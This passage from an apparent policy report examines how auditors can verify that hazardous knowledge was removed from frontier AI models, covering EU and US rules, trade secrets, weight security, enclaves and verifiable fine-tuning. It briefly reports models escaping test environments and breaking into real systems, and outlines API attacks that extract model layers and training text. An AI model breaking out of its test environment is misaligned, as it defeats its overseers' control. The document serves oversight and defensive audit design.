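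A forget set is data and not obviously part of a model, so the Commission would do better to request it under Article 91, its power to demand documents and information. Another advantage of Article 91 is that the Act allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers. For the Code, the forget set fits the phrase "relevant training data" quite well, since most unlearning methods train on it. But text that a filter removed never became training data, so a developer could read the phrase as covering only the text it kept. An auditor would then see that text but couldn't check what the filter removed.

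The regulation doesn't mention fine-tuning. Modifying the system's state "during interaction" sounds more like changing activations, as in Che and colleagues' latent attacks, than training. The Commission can fine-tune the model itself if it receives the weights. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the Commission's decision should list fine-tuning among the required tools, along with the settings the auditor must be able to control.

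### Who can act as the Commission's expert

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint members of its scientific panel directly. Under Article 3 of the regulation, it must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any developer, and review contracts between the expert and any developer over at least the previous 12 months.

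Many people who know how to test frontier models have worked with the companies that make them, as SecureBio has with OpenAI and METR with Anthropic. The regulation asks the Commission to take such ties into account but doesn't automatically exclude anyone for them. If the Commission treated these ties strictly, few experienced testers would be left, at least until more people had gained their experience working only for public bodies.

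A developer can object to an expert in writing. The Commission may then end the appointment if, among other grounds, the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. A developer would find it hard to use this procedure merely to remove an expert it considered too thorough.

### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on voluntary promises. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as the signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

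*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document with four layers of oversight. Each company sets up controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

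The auditor therefore examines the company's controls. Suppose a company monitors biological risk with a multiple-choice test, and its unlearned model scores no better than chance. An auditor could confirm that staff ran the test correctly and acted on the result, without checking whether 16 steps of fine-tuning would restore the knowledge. A more demanding auditor could reasonably say that a control doesn't work if it misses suppressed knowledge. The four layers allow both approaches.

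They also include no terms on access to weights, checkpoints, training data or fine-tuning. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them. But her example applies directly to removal, because an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope can issue a favourable report that customers mistake for a broader endorsement. A model could be described as "externally audited" even if nobody outside the company had fine-tuned it.

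In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Some auditors may have to agree on the scope of their work a month before the standards exist. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

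The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, focuses on controls to stop models from accessing technical systems "in unexpected ways", a response to models that got out of their test environments. The first audits may not cover removed knowledge unless a company has made a removal claim that its auditor wants to examine.

### State laws

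Illinois's July 2026 law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

An annual audit is badly timed for claims about individual models. At the pace of OpenAI's two Astra releases, a yearly audit would cover four or five models. If one of them had open weights, people might download it for months before the auditor examined it. Requiring a developer to undergo an audit also doesn't by itself entitle the auditor to a particular checkpoint.

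Neither California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, nor New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires an annual audit. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The reporting deadlines are 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers. California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, which could include a false claim that knowledge was removed. Someone would still need access to the model to show that the claim was false.

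### Trade secrets

Under the European Commission's regulation, trade secrecy does not justify refusing access, but it does limit how the information can be handled afterwards. Experts must commit to confidentiality and adequate security before they see anything, and the Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to maintain that security.

More detailed rules apply if the Commission opens proceedings that could end in a fine. A developer that disputes the Commission's findings may want to see the evidence, which could include another company's secrets if, for example, the Commission used a rival's filtered model as a reference. The developer would get a redacted version of the documents cited against it. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts could normally see the unredacted file, provided they don't share its contents, even with their client. In exceptional cases the Commission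 can withhold a document from them too.

The Commission can make companies justify each confidentiality claim, document by document, and supply a redacted version with a short description of what they removed. If they don't, it may treat the information as not confidential. It can also disclose information that really is confidential when there is an overriding interest in disclosure, but it must give the company at least a week to object.

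Under the Code, evaluators who need access to commercially confidential information must agree to protect it. SB 53 deals mainly with what developers publish. It lets them redact trade secrets from published documents if they explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted information for five years.

In a Commission case, the developer proposes redactions and the Commission decides on them. The accord's published terms include no comparable procedure, so each company and its auditor will presumably settle confidentiality by contract. The contract may let the developer decide what to redact, as METR's arrangement with Anthropic did.

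### Public powers and private contracts

If a developer refuses to host its pre-removal checkpoint, the Commission can order access and impose a fine, although it may first have to win the argument about models in development. A private auditor cannot force the developer to produce the file, but it can lower its confidence, decline to issue an opinion or, if its contract allows, tell the public what was missing.

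A private firm can benefit from the Commission's powers if the Commission appoints it as an expert, but it then works on the Commission's behalf. It can't order an evaluation itself, and its duty of confidentiality would probably prevent it from publishing the results on its own. The Commission also has limited staff and many other risks to investigate, so audits of most removal claims will depend on private contracts, even in Europe.

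Those contracts can borrow the regulation's ban on constraints that materially impede an evaluation and the Code's ban on storing an evaluator's inputs and outputs. The contracts should also fill the gaps in both texts by listing the pre-removal checkpoint, the forget set and the fine-tuning settings individually, and by requiring the developer to keep the checkpoint until the audit is over. The six companies that signed the accord have until 31 December to hire their auditors. An auditor that wants to fine-tune a model should ask for permission before it signs, because the accord gives it no right to demand this later.

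## What developers could lose by granting deeper access

A developer is likely to object on security grounds if an auditor asks for fine-tuning rights and the pre-removal checkpoint. The objection can refer to four losses, which come from different items in a removal audit.

| Possible loss | Items that create it |
|---|---|
| Stolen weights | A copy of the weights on the auditor's machines, or direct control of the servers that hold them |
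| Exposed training methods and data | The removal method and its settings, forget and retain sets, filter rules, searches of the training data; to a small extent, token probabilities |
| A leaked dangerous version of the model | The pre-removal checkpoint, the model without refusal training, and any copy in which fine-tuning has brought the knowledge back |
| Knowledge carried to competitors | Whatever the auditor's staff read or hear, if they also work for rivals |

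A relearning audit that recovers the removed knowledge creates a new, dangerous model. If the auditor used a hosted service, that model stays on the developer's servers, so the auditor has no weights to lose.

### Expert ratings of each kind of access

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rated such risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They drew on 39 experts, including staff of AI companies and evaluators, and held three online workshops in late 2025. Their matrix rates types of access on seven categories of risk and adds weaponisation as a possible outcome. It has eight rows, although their summary counts six types of access. The table shows the four rows most relevant to a removal audit, with a dash where they gave no rating.

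| Risk | Reading model internals | Changing model internals | Training data | Compute infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | High | Medium | – | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction (learning enough to build a similar model) | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Model manipulation | – | High | Medium | Medium |
| Bypassing safeguards | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Accidental exposure | High | Medium | High | Medium |
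| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Access that outlasts the evaluation | – | High | – | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |

A "high" rating means that the access is a primary route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it, but not that the harm is likely. The ratings are expert judgements informed by research and reported incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Nobody has counted how often evaluations lead to thefts. Google, which has an interest in how much access evaluators get, supported the project, though evaluators also helped to shape the matrix. The matrix covers only closed models and leaves out access by government regulators, so it does not rate the European Commission's powers.

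The rows are also too broad for a removal audit. "Reading model internals" covers both copying the weights and viewing a few activations through an interface. The high rating for theft is based on someone taking the weights directly, which the interface would not allow. "Changing model internals" covers both fine-tuning and direct editing of safety controls. A hidden trigger planted by an attacker does the most harm if customers use the model, but a relearning audit alters a separate copy that the developer can delete. The high rating for weaponisation does fit that copy, because the auditor trained it to recover the hazardous knowledge.

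A removal audit also avoids most of the risks of giving access to compute infrastructure, because the auditor needs processor time and control of the training settings but not an administrator's login. The risk from sharing training data is harder to dismiss. The matrix rates it high for capability reconstruction because training methods and data pipelines amount to a blueprint for the model. A forget set of virology papers would not help anyone build a capable general model, but an auditor who can search the whole training corpus might learn a good deal about how the developer built one.

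### What a model's outputs reveal

A model's outputs can reveal information about it even when the developer keeps the weights private. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator could work out details of a model's architecture from its log-probabilities. They cite *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, in which Carlini and colleagues (2024) did this to commercial models through the ordinary API.

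The attack uses the last step of the model's arithmetic:

$$z = Wx$$

Here $x$ is the list of $h$ numbers that the last hidden layer produces, and $h$ is called the *hidden dimension*. The final layer $W$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and $z$ is the resulting list of scores, which the model converts into probabilities. The vocabulary has far more than $h$ tokens, but at most $h$ of the score lists can be linearly independent, however many prompts an attacker sends. The attacker can therefore find $h$ by counting the independent lists, then use a standard matrix decomposition to recover $W$ up to an unknown $h \times h$ transformation.

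Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under 20 dollars and found that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT, and estimated that extracting its whole final layer would cost under 2,000 dollars. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

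The attack recovers only a small part of a model. In a model with seven billion weights, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the final layer holds about 131 million weights, or 2 per cent. Keeping the hidden dimension secret also matters less than it did, since anyone can find the hidden dimension of a strong open-weight model in its files. An auditor computing the log-probability gap needs one number per submitted answer, so the developer does not have to restore the features that Carlini and colleagues exploited.

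Outputs can reveal training text too. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries. A competitor would probably gain more from *distillation*, training its own model on another model's answers. Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to OpenAI's models through automated querying.

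Paying customers can attempt all of these attacks too. A removal audit would also provide poor material for distillation. In the earlier example, it produces 480,000 answers, but they all respond to the same 1,000 questions and come from copies altered by fine-tuning. At an assumed 3 kilobytes each, the answers would total about 1.4 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of Kimi K3's weight file.

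### Leaks through evaluators and contractors

In the best-known loss of weights through outside researchers, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023 without adequate controls on the files, as Hurel and colleagues recount. The full weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta could not recall them.

A leak in April 2026 was more like one an audit could cause. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, to selected organisations. A small group in a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. It was still using the model when Bloomberg first reported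 the access two weeks later, though apparently not for attacks.

These users could query the model, but there is no report that they obtained its weights. According to CAL-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a California state security bulletin, Anthropic said it had found no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment, and it later revoked the access. If the contractor had been hosting a copy of the weights, revoking a login might have come too late to protect them. Even without the weights, two weeks of queries to a hosted pre-removal checkpoint could have been enough for the group to get help with dangerous biology.

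To find the model, the group also used details from an earlier breach at Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI companies with training data. The attackers used a poisoned version of an open-source library and may have taken information about how leading models are trained, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Meta suspended its work with Mercor. The two cases show how a leak of apparently minor information from one supplier can help someone misuse access through another.

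Hurel and colleagues also describe a lapse that led to no known misuse. A contractor left open a folder listing which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models.

There seems to be no public case of an auditor carrying one developer's secrets to another, though such a case might never become public, since the rival would have no reason to report it. But evaluators already commonly serve several competitors. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), the security firm Irregular tested models for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In May 2026, models from all four broke into real companies' systems during its tests, and Irregular later attributed the breaches to a single issue. No secrets passed between the four companies, but the case shows that one evaluator's mistake can affect most of the industry.

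### Which secrets are worth protecting

When Google agreed to sign the EU's AI code of practice, it warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could "chill European model development and deployment", according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI code of practice*. Microsoft made more specific objections in two papers it sent to the German economics ministry in early 2025, as the German parliament's *Lobbyregister* (2025) records.

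*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (Microsoft, 2025) treats a description of each training stage as a possible trade secret and objects to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (Microsoft, 2025) objects to disclosing unusual features of the architecture, the number of data points to two significant figures, and the methods used to generate synthetic data. It also asks the drafters to drop their emphasis on white-box and grey-box access. On this point it argues for more flexible methods of outside assessment, such as bug bounties, and does not mention trade secrets.

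To check a removal claim, an auditor needs to know the order of the training stages, because later training can restore removed knowledge and because the auditor has to identify the right checkpoint. If a model wrote some of the training text, the auditor would also need to know which model it was and whether the text was filtered. Text from an older, unfiltered model could carry hazardous knowledge into the new one even if the developer had filtered all the web data. The auditor doesn't need to know the unusual features of the architecture, rarely needs exact data counts, and probably doesn't need the full recipe for the synthetic text.

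Much of the rest is already public. Researchers have published RMU, NPO and most of the other removal methods discussed earlier, and *Deep Ignorance* describes its filters in detail. A developer's secrets are more likely to be its settings, error rates and choice of data. Settings tuned for one model may soon be out of date. OpenAI, for example, replaced GPT-6 Astra after 75 days. A rival that copied a good removal method would mainly gain a safer model, which would take few customers away from the developer that invented the method.

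Developers have a stronger case for keeping their data pipelines secret, because these can stay useful through several generations of models. When development is fast, even a few months' advantage is valuable, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's evidence on AI research. A search of the training data could also turn up text that the developer had no right to use. The legal liability would be costly, but it isn't a trade secret and doesn't justify leaving a safety claim unchecked.

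Some information is both commercially sensitive and essential to the audit. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites an unnamed person familiar with past dealings with AI companies, who said that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge risk. For example, a rival could copy a biology filter's threshold, but an auditor needs it to estimate how much hazardous text got through. In such cases, the developer has a good argument for restricting who sees the information and what the auditor publishes, but a weak one for withholding it from the auditor.

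### Auditors who work for several companies

Reuters also reports that AI companies worry that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. The companies have discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Charnock and colleagues describe a subtler risk, that evaluators could pass on tacit knowledge unintentionally.

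The risk that an auditor will carry what they learn to a rival is difficult to separate from what makes them useful. Someone who has seen a removal method fail at one company will know where to attack it at the next. They keep that experience after the contract ends, and a confidentiality agreement cannot stop it from guiding their choice of tests. A developer can fairly insist that an auditor not tell a rival which layers were changed or which documents were filtered. But requiring that the auditor had never worked for a rival would exclude many of the people most likely to find a flaw.

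The companies seem to consider some testing by competitors acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to agreeing to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. The deal would not necessarily have included access to weights or training data, but it would have let direct competitors look for weaknesses in each other's models.

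### Employees, cloud companies and partners

An audit team of five would add few people to those who already have access to a frontier company's secrets. In 2025 American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing information about its AI data centres. OpenAI fired three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of confidential information (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*). Many more people have access through suppliers and partners. One security executive estimated that thousands of people at about 40 partner companies probably had access to Anthropic's Mythos model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*).

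Most of those people could only query the model. Cloud companies hold something more sensitive, the model weights, because they run the models on their own machines. Amazon offered fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku through Bedrock while developing models of its own. Anthropic therefore trusted a competitor's technical and contractual controls, although this does not mean that Amazon's staff could read Claude's weights. A developer that accepts such controls for sales should explain why similar ones would not be enough for an audit.

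The best reply is that the number of people with access is a poor measure of the risk. The forum members reportedly got into Mythos with one contractor's credentials and some details from the Mercor breach. Employees work on monitored machines and have salaries and shares to lose, whereas an auditor is a separate organisation with its own laptops, suppliers and security weaknesses. An auditor that kept several developers' checkpoints from before the removal would be an especially attractive target, and few non-profit evaluators could defend themselves against a state's intelligence service.

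This reply is persuasive against sending files to the auditor. It is much weaker against letting the auditor run tests on the developer's own servers, which exposes the weights to few additional people. Stolen credentials would still be a danger, but the developer could shut off access when it noticed the theft.

### When the weights are about to become public

If a developer plans to publish a model's weights in a month, someone who steals them from the auditor gets them only a month early. The theft could reduce publicity at launch, but it would not expose anything about the weights that the developer planned to keep secret. A leak would be serious, however, if the audit found that removal had failed, because the developer would want to repair the model before release and the faulty version would already have spread. That is a reason to protect the weights during the audit, but a developer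 confident enough to publish them has little basis for arguing that an auditor must never hold them.

A developer that publishes a model can still keep the training data, filter rules and forget set private. Publication doesn't make the pre-removal checkpoint any less dangerous, so the developer can reasonably refuse to let it leave its servers.

The auditor's results are more sensitive when the weights are public. Suppose the auditor has found a combination of training text and settings that restores the knowledge. Outsiders could use it on a closed model only if the developer sold a suitable fine-tuning service, but anyone could use it on an open-weight model after release, without repeating the search. A saved low-rank adapter would be worse, because it is a small file that users could simply add to the published model. The RUSI matrix gives no guidance here because it leaves out open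 models, but a developer should worry more about that adapter than about an early copy of weights it planned to release.

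## Security duties on auditors and ways to test without handing over weights

An auditor that stores a copy of a closed model's weights gives thieves a second target. If that copy is easier to steal, the developer's own defences hardly matter. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND warns that this is true of any less secure copy. The report draws partly on interviews with 32 experts and sets out five security levels for AI developers.

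### The level an auditor would have to match

Each level includes the controls of the levels below it. SL1 protects only against amateurs, according to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI. SL2 applies standard good practice across the organisation but does not cover theft by insiders. The table shows the top three levels.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the requirements |
|---|---|---|
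| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | Dedicated devices for the weights; staff use them only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights; supervised access for everyone; eight layers |

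RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the highest of its security levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) builds on RAND's levels by setting requirements for SL5, starting with those that take years to prepare for, such as those for buildings and hardware.

RAND wrote its security levels (SLs) for developers, not auditors. An auditor that receives the weights should protect them at least as well as the developer does. SL3 is a sensible minimum for a checkpoint saved before hazardous biology knowledge was removed, because someone on the auditor's staff could steal the file. If a foreign intelligence service might want the checkpoint, the auditor needs SL4.

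No auditor outside government appears to have published evidence that it meets SL3. Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving evaluators access, and they propose assessing each evaluator's security before access begins. Security expertise doesn't guarantee a safe test. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that the firm's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, which identifies 38 ways of attacking a developer. Yet models from four companies broke into real systems during Irregular's tests.

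RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to limit access to the low tens of people. Under that limit, an audit team of five would be a substantial addition.

### What an auditor holding the weights would have to do

Hurel and colleagues assign all technical controls to the developer, and most procedural and contractual controls to both the developer and the auditor. That division suits a test on the developer's servers, but an auditor that holds the weights has to take over the technical controls too. The table adapts their controls, and some of RAND's, for an auditor that holds the weights.

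| Duty | What the auditor would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated machines | Keep the weights on dedicated computers without an internet connection, in a guarded room | Few auditors own a cluster large enough for a frontier model |
| Vetted staff | Screen everyone with access and require two people to approve any copy | Screening takes time and shrinks a small pool of experts |
| Access logs | Record every session and keep the log where the team cannot edit it | A log may reveal a theft only after it has happened |
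| Time limits | Use accounts that expire automatically and close those of people who leave | Repeating the audit needs new approval |
| Deletion | Destroy the weights, every fine-tuned copy and every adapter before a witness | Nobody can prove that no copy survives |
| Liability | Report breaches within an agreed number of hours and carry insurance | A non-profit could not pay for a stolen frontier model |

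Encryption makes deletion easier to trust. If the developer controls the decryption key, it can withdraw the key when the audit ends, which makes the stored file useless. Any decrypted copy that someone made while the weights were in use would remain usable.

Unlimited liability would leave auditing to governments and very large firms. A fairer contract would make the auditor liable for careless handling, up to an insured amount. It would also protect good-faith testing, as Hurel and colleagues propose, including relearning runs that restore dangerous knowledge.

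### Testing on the developer's premises

The auditor can avoid most of these duties by working on the developer's machines. Charnock and colleagues list measures that other industries use for visiting inspectors, including document review rooms, escorts and accounts that expire automatically. METR's six-person team at Anthropic has a broadly similar arrangement, although it studies other questions.

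During an on-site visit, an auditor can carry out every part of a removal audit with existing technology. The auditor can fine-tune on a full cluster, write its own loss functions and search the training data. No frontier company seems to have published an account of a removal audit done this way.

The weights are safer during a visit, but the developer's methods are more exposed. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's approach to cover technical know-how and warn that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of it away. Their main remedy is to divide information among people who need different parts of it. In an audit, the person checking the biology filter would not need to see the settings of the removal method. But if the team is divided too strictly, nobody will notice that a gap in the filter matches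 a weakness in the method.

### Sending code to hosted weights

With a structured remote interface, the auditor sends a program to the developer's servers. The servers run it with access to the weights, in an environment with no outside connection, and return only agreed kinds of results. The program could train the model, prune it or fit a probe to its activations, which is much more than a commercial fine-tuning service allows.

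A cap on the volume of results would slow theft through this interface. The 480,000 answers in the earlier example came to about 1.4 gigabytes. If the interface allowed only that much every 15 working days, copying a 1.56-terabyte file, the size of Kimi K3, would take more than 60 years. Some of RAND's experts called such caps very useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. A cap seems easier to justify for an audit than for a public product, because the auditor can estimate its output in advance. It would not stop someone from taking a small adapter, but an adapter for a closed model is of little use without the weights.

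Charnock and colleagues recommend structured interfaces, but there seem to be no published pilots at frontier companies, and so no measurements of the overhead. The developer may also insist on reading the auditor's program before running it, to check that it is safe, and would then learn how the test works.

### Secure enclaves

A *secure enclave* is hardware that runs a computation while hiding the data and code from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the memory with keys the operator never holds. Before the auditor sends anything, the hardware produces a signed measurement of the software it has loaded, a step called *attestation*. If that software checks the weights against a deposited hash, the auditor can also confirm which model it is testing. The developer can check that the same software will not release the weights.

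RAND's experts strongly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was an important next step, though RAND considered it unready for production. It has since become much more practical. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared runs with and without it on one machine with eight B200 processors. With it, a training step took 13 per cent longer for a model with 41 billion weights and 11 per cent longer for a mixture of experts with about 43 billion. For answering queries, the penalty was 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software but reached 39 per cent with one unmodified package. On an older H100 processor, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found delays of about 21 per cent for a 7-billion-weight model and 27 to 30 per cent for a 30-billion-weight one.

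These costs are low enough for an audit. Computing 13 per cent more would add at most about 700 dollars to the price given earlier for 50 fine-tuning runs on a 6.9-billion-weight model. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business. They measured only speed, so their results are not evidence that the protection would withstand an attack.

Size is a bigger obstacle than speed. The eight processors together have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory. At 16 bytes per weight, that limits full fine-tuning to models with roughly 90 billion weights, and Kimi K3's file alone would not fit. Larger models need several machines, but the protection blocks direct transfers between a network card and a processor's memory, so data must move between machines by a slower route. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this would slow training.

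An enclave can already support scoring, probes, pruning and relearning on models that fit in one machine, but long relearning runs on the largest models still need another approach.

### Recording a training run and checking parts of it

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for customers who fine-tune a proprietary model without receiving its weights. The developer trains on ordinary processors, with an enclave used only to check the work afterwards.

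1. The developer publishes a hash of the base model before it agrees to any particular job.
2. During training, it divides the computation into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. It stores the values at the edges of each block and sends their hashes to the customer.
3. When training is over, the customer chooses some blocks at random.
4. An enclave at the developer's site loads those blocks, repeats the arithmetic and reports whether the results match.

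The enclave in the tests had only 16 gigabytes of memory, which was enough because it never needed the whole model. With medium-sized blocks, recording made full fine-tuning 21 per cent slower for Llama-3.1-8B and 17 per cent slower for Qwen3-14B. Checking one block took 48 seconds for the Llama model and 78 seconds for the Qwen model.

A long relearning audit would need a lot of storage. The 8-billion-weight model produced 146 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 training examples. At the batch size of 16 used in that test, a run of 10,000 steps would produce about 11 terabytes, and longer texts would produce more. The developer could delete the records after each check but would have to protect them carefully until then, because they contain weights from a model that may have recovered dangerous knowledge.

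Random checks suit this problem because of how a dishonest developer would have to cheat. To make relearning fail, it might skip updates or secretly lower the learning rate. In Che and colleagues' experiments, a single honest training step often restored much of the knowledge, so the developer would probably have to spoil most of the run. If $k$ of $N$ steps are false and the auditor checks $s$ of them at random, it finds at least one with probability

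$$1 - \binom{N-k}{s}\Big/\binom{N}{s}$$

Ten checks among 200 steps would catch the fraud 99.9 per cent of the time if 100 steps were false, but only 5 per cent of the time if one were.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) removes the small numerical tolerance that AFTUNE allows. The provider seals its records before anyone randomly picks the steps to check, and the auditor must then reproduce those steps bit for bit. This worked for all 2,100 steps replayed on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. In a trial on a 7-billion-weight model, the auditor caught a falsified record after replaying 34 steps. Training that model took 13 to 50 per cent longer, depending on the length of the texts, almost entirely because the processors had to use repeatable arithmetic.

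The auditor in Xia and colleagues' scheme needs the checkpoints and the training batches, so the scheme is useful when the auditor already has the weights or is visiting the developer. AFTUNE is the better fit when the weights must stay hidden. Neither system hides the auditor's training text from the developer.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let the auditor confirm a result without seeing the weights or trusting special hardware. The developer commits to the weights with a hash-like value, then produces a proof that a given answer came from running those weights on a given question. The auditor checks the proof on its own computer.

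Producing these proofs is still slow. Jin and colleagues cite a system that took up to 15 minutes to prove one token from a 13-billion-weight model. At that rate, proving 480,000 one-letter answers would take almost 14 years on one such system. Proving a random sample of 100 would take about a day, so an auditor could use proofs to help check that the developer had not invented the scores.

Proofs about training are further from practical use in relearning tests. In *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) present a method for proving that a fine-tuned model differs from its base only in a declared way, such as by a low-rank change or a limited distance. They tested it on synthetic data and GPT-2, a small model from 2019. If it worked on larger models, it could show that a developer's unlearning had barely changed the weights, but not how much knowledge further training could bring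 back.

### When the developer can watch the test

A developer that hosts the audit may be able to read the auditor's questions, train its next model on them, or secretly substitute a safer model. The arrangements differ in how well they prevent these problems.

| Arrangement | Parts of a removal audit it could support | Published tests | Can the developer read the questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to the developer | All | None for removal | Usually |
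| Remote interface | Scoring, internal tests, relearning | None for removal | Usually |
| Enclave on one machine | Scoring, internal tests, relearning if the model fits | Training at about 43 billion weights; queries at up to 397 billion | No, if the protection holds |
| Recorded training with spot checks | Relearning | Up to 14 billion weights | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Small samples of answers; limits on how far weights moved | One token at 13 billion weights | Yes, in the usual design |

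Ordinary security rules make the problem worse. SL3 includes monitoring sensitive use of the weights, blocking suspicious queries and limiting the number of queries per account. A removal audit needs a great many queries, most of them suspicious. Without an exemption, the developer's security staff would read the auditor's questions, and its software might stop the test. The European Commission can order a developer to disable logging, but a private auditor has to negotiate this in its contract.

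Depositing hashes of the weights and the questions beforehand makes substitution harder. The records of a training run must also include the model's hash. When Xia and colleagues left it out, someone could swap the base model undetected.

The auditor should wait until the developer has submitted all its hashes before starting its checks. Jin and colleagues warn that if a customer starts checking during training, the provider may learn the customer's habits and cheat where checks seem unlikely.

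Attestation shows which weights an enclave loaded, but the developer could still use different weights to answer the public's questions. To guard against this, the developer could run the public service in enclaves too, or let the auditor check a random sample of its answers. AFTUNE can do such checks, and it slowed each query by about 4 to 15 per cent on the two language models tested. Jin and colleagues found that the usual 16-bit arithmetic is imprecise enough to hide tampering, so the service would need to use 32-bit arithmetic for the checked answers.

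### A worked arrangement for relearning

Suppose a developer says it has removed specialist virology knowledge from a closed model with 70 billion weights. The developer won't let the weights leave its data centre, and the auditor won't reveal its questions. An enclave on one eight-processor machine could meet both conditions. Full fine-tuning needs about 1.12 of the machine's 1.46 terabytes of memory, which leaves about 0.34 terabytes for activations.

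1. The developer deposits hashes of the pre-removal checkpoint and the final model with a regulator. The auditor deposits hashes of its questions and training texts.
2. Both sides approve a small program that controls what may leave the enclave. It allows scores and a limited number of written answers, encrypted for the auditor, but no weights or adapters.
3. The machine attests that it is running this program. The program checks both models against their hashes, and only then does the auditor send its questions, texts and attack code.
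4. The auditor scores both models and then trains each of them 24 times, using six learning rates, two splits of the facts, and both low-rank and full updates. It can add attacks designed for the disclosed removal method, because it controls the code.
5. The auditor repeats its most successful attack with a new random seed. The enclave then discards its keys, which makes the fine-tuned copies unreadable.
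6. The auditor publishes the highest score for each model, the number of runs and any interruption by the developer.

A run of 305 million tokens would take about eight hours at the training speed Asad and Grunseid measured inside an enclave. All 48 runs would take about 16 days on one machine, or 8 days on two. The auditor would still need expiring accounts, hardware login keys and an isolated computer for the written answers, but not a data centre that meets SL4.

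For a model with a trillion weights, the developer would have to train on an ordinary cluster, with AFTUNE's records and spot checks in place of the enclave. The developer would therefore see the training texts. The auditor could still keep the questions hidden by scoring the finished copies inside an enclave, but only if a compressed version fitted on one machine. Nobody has yet published a test of this kind of recording on a model that large.
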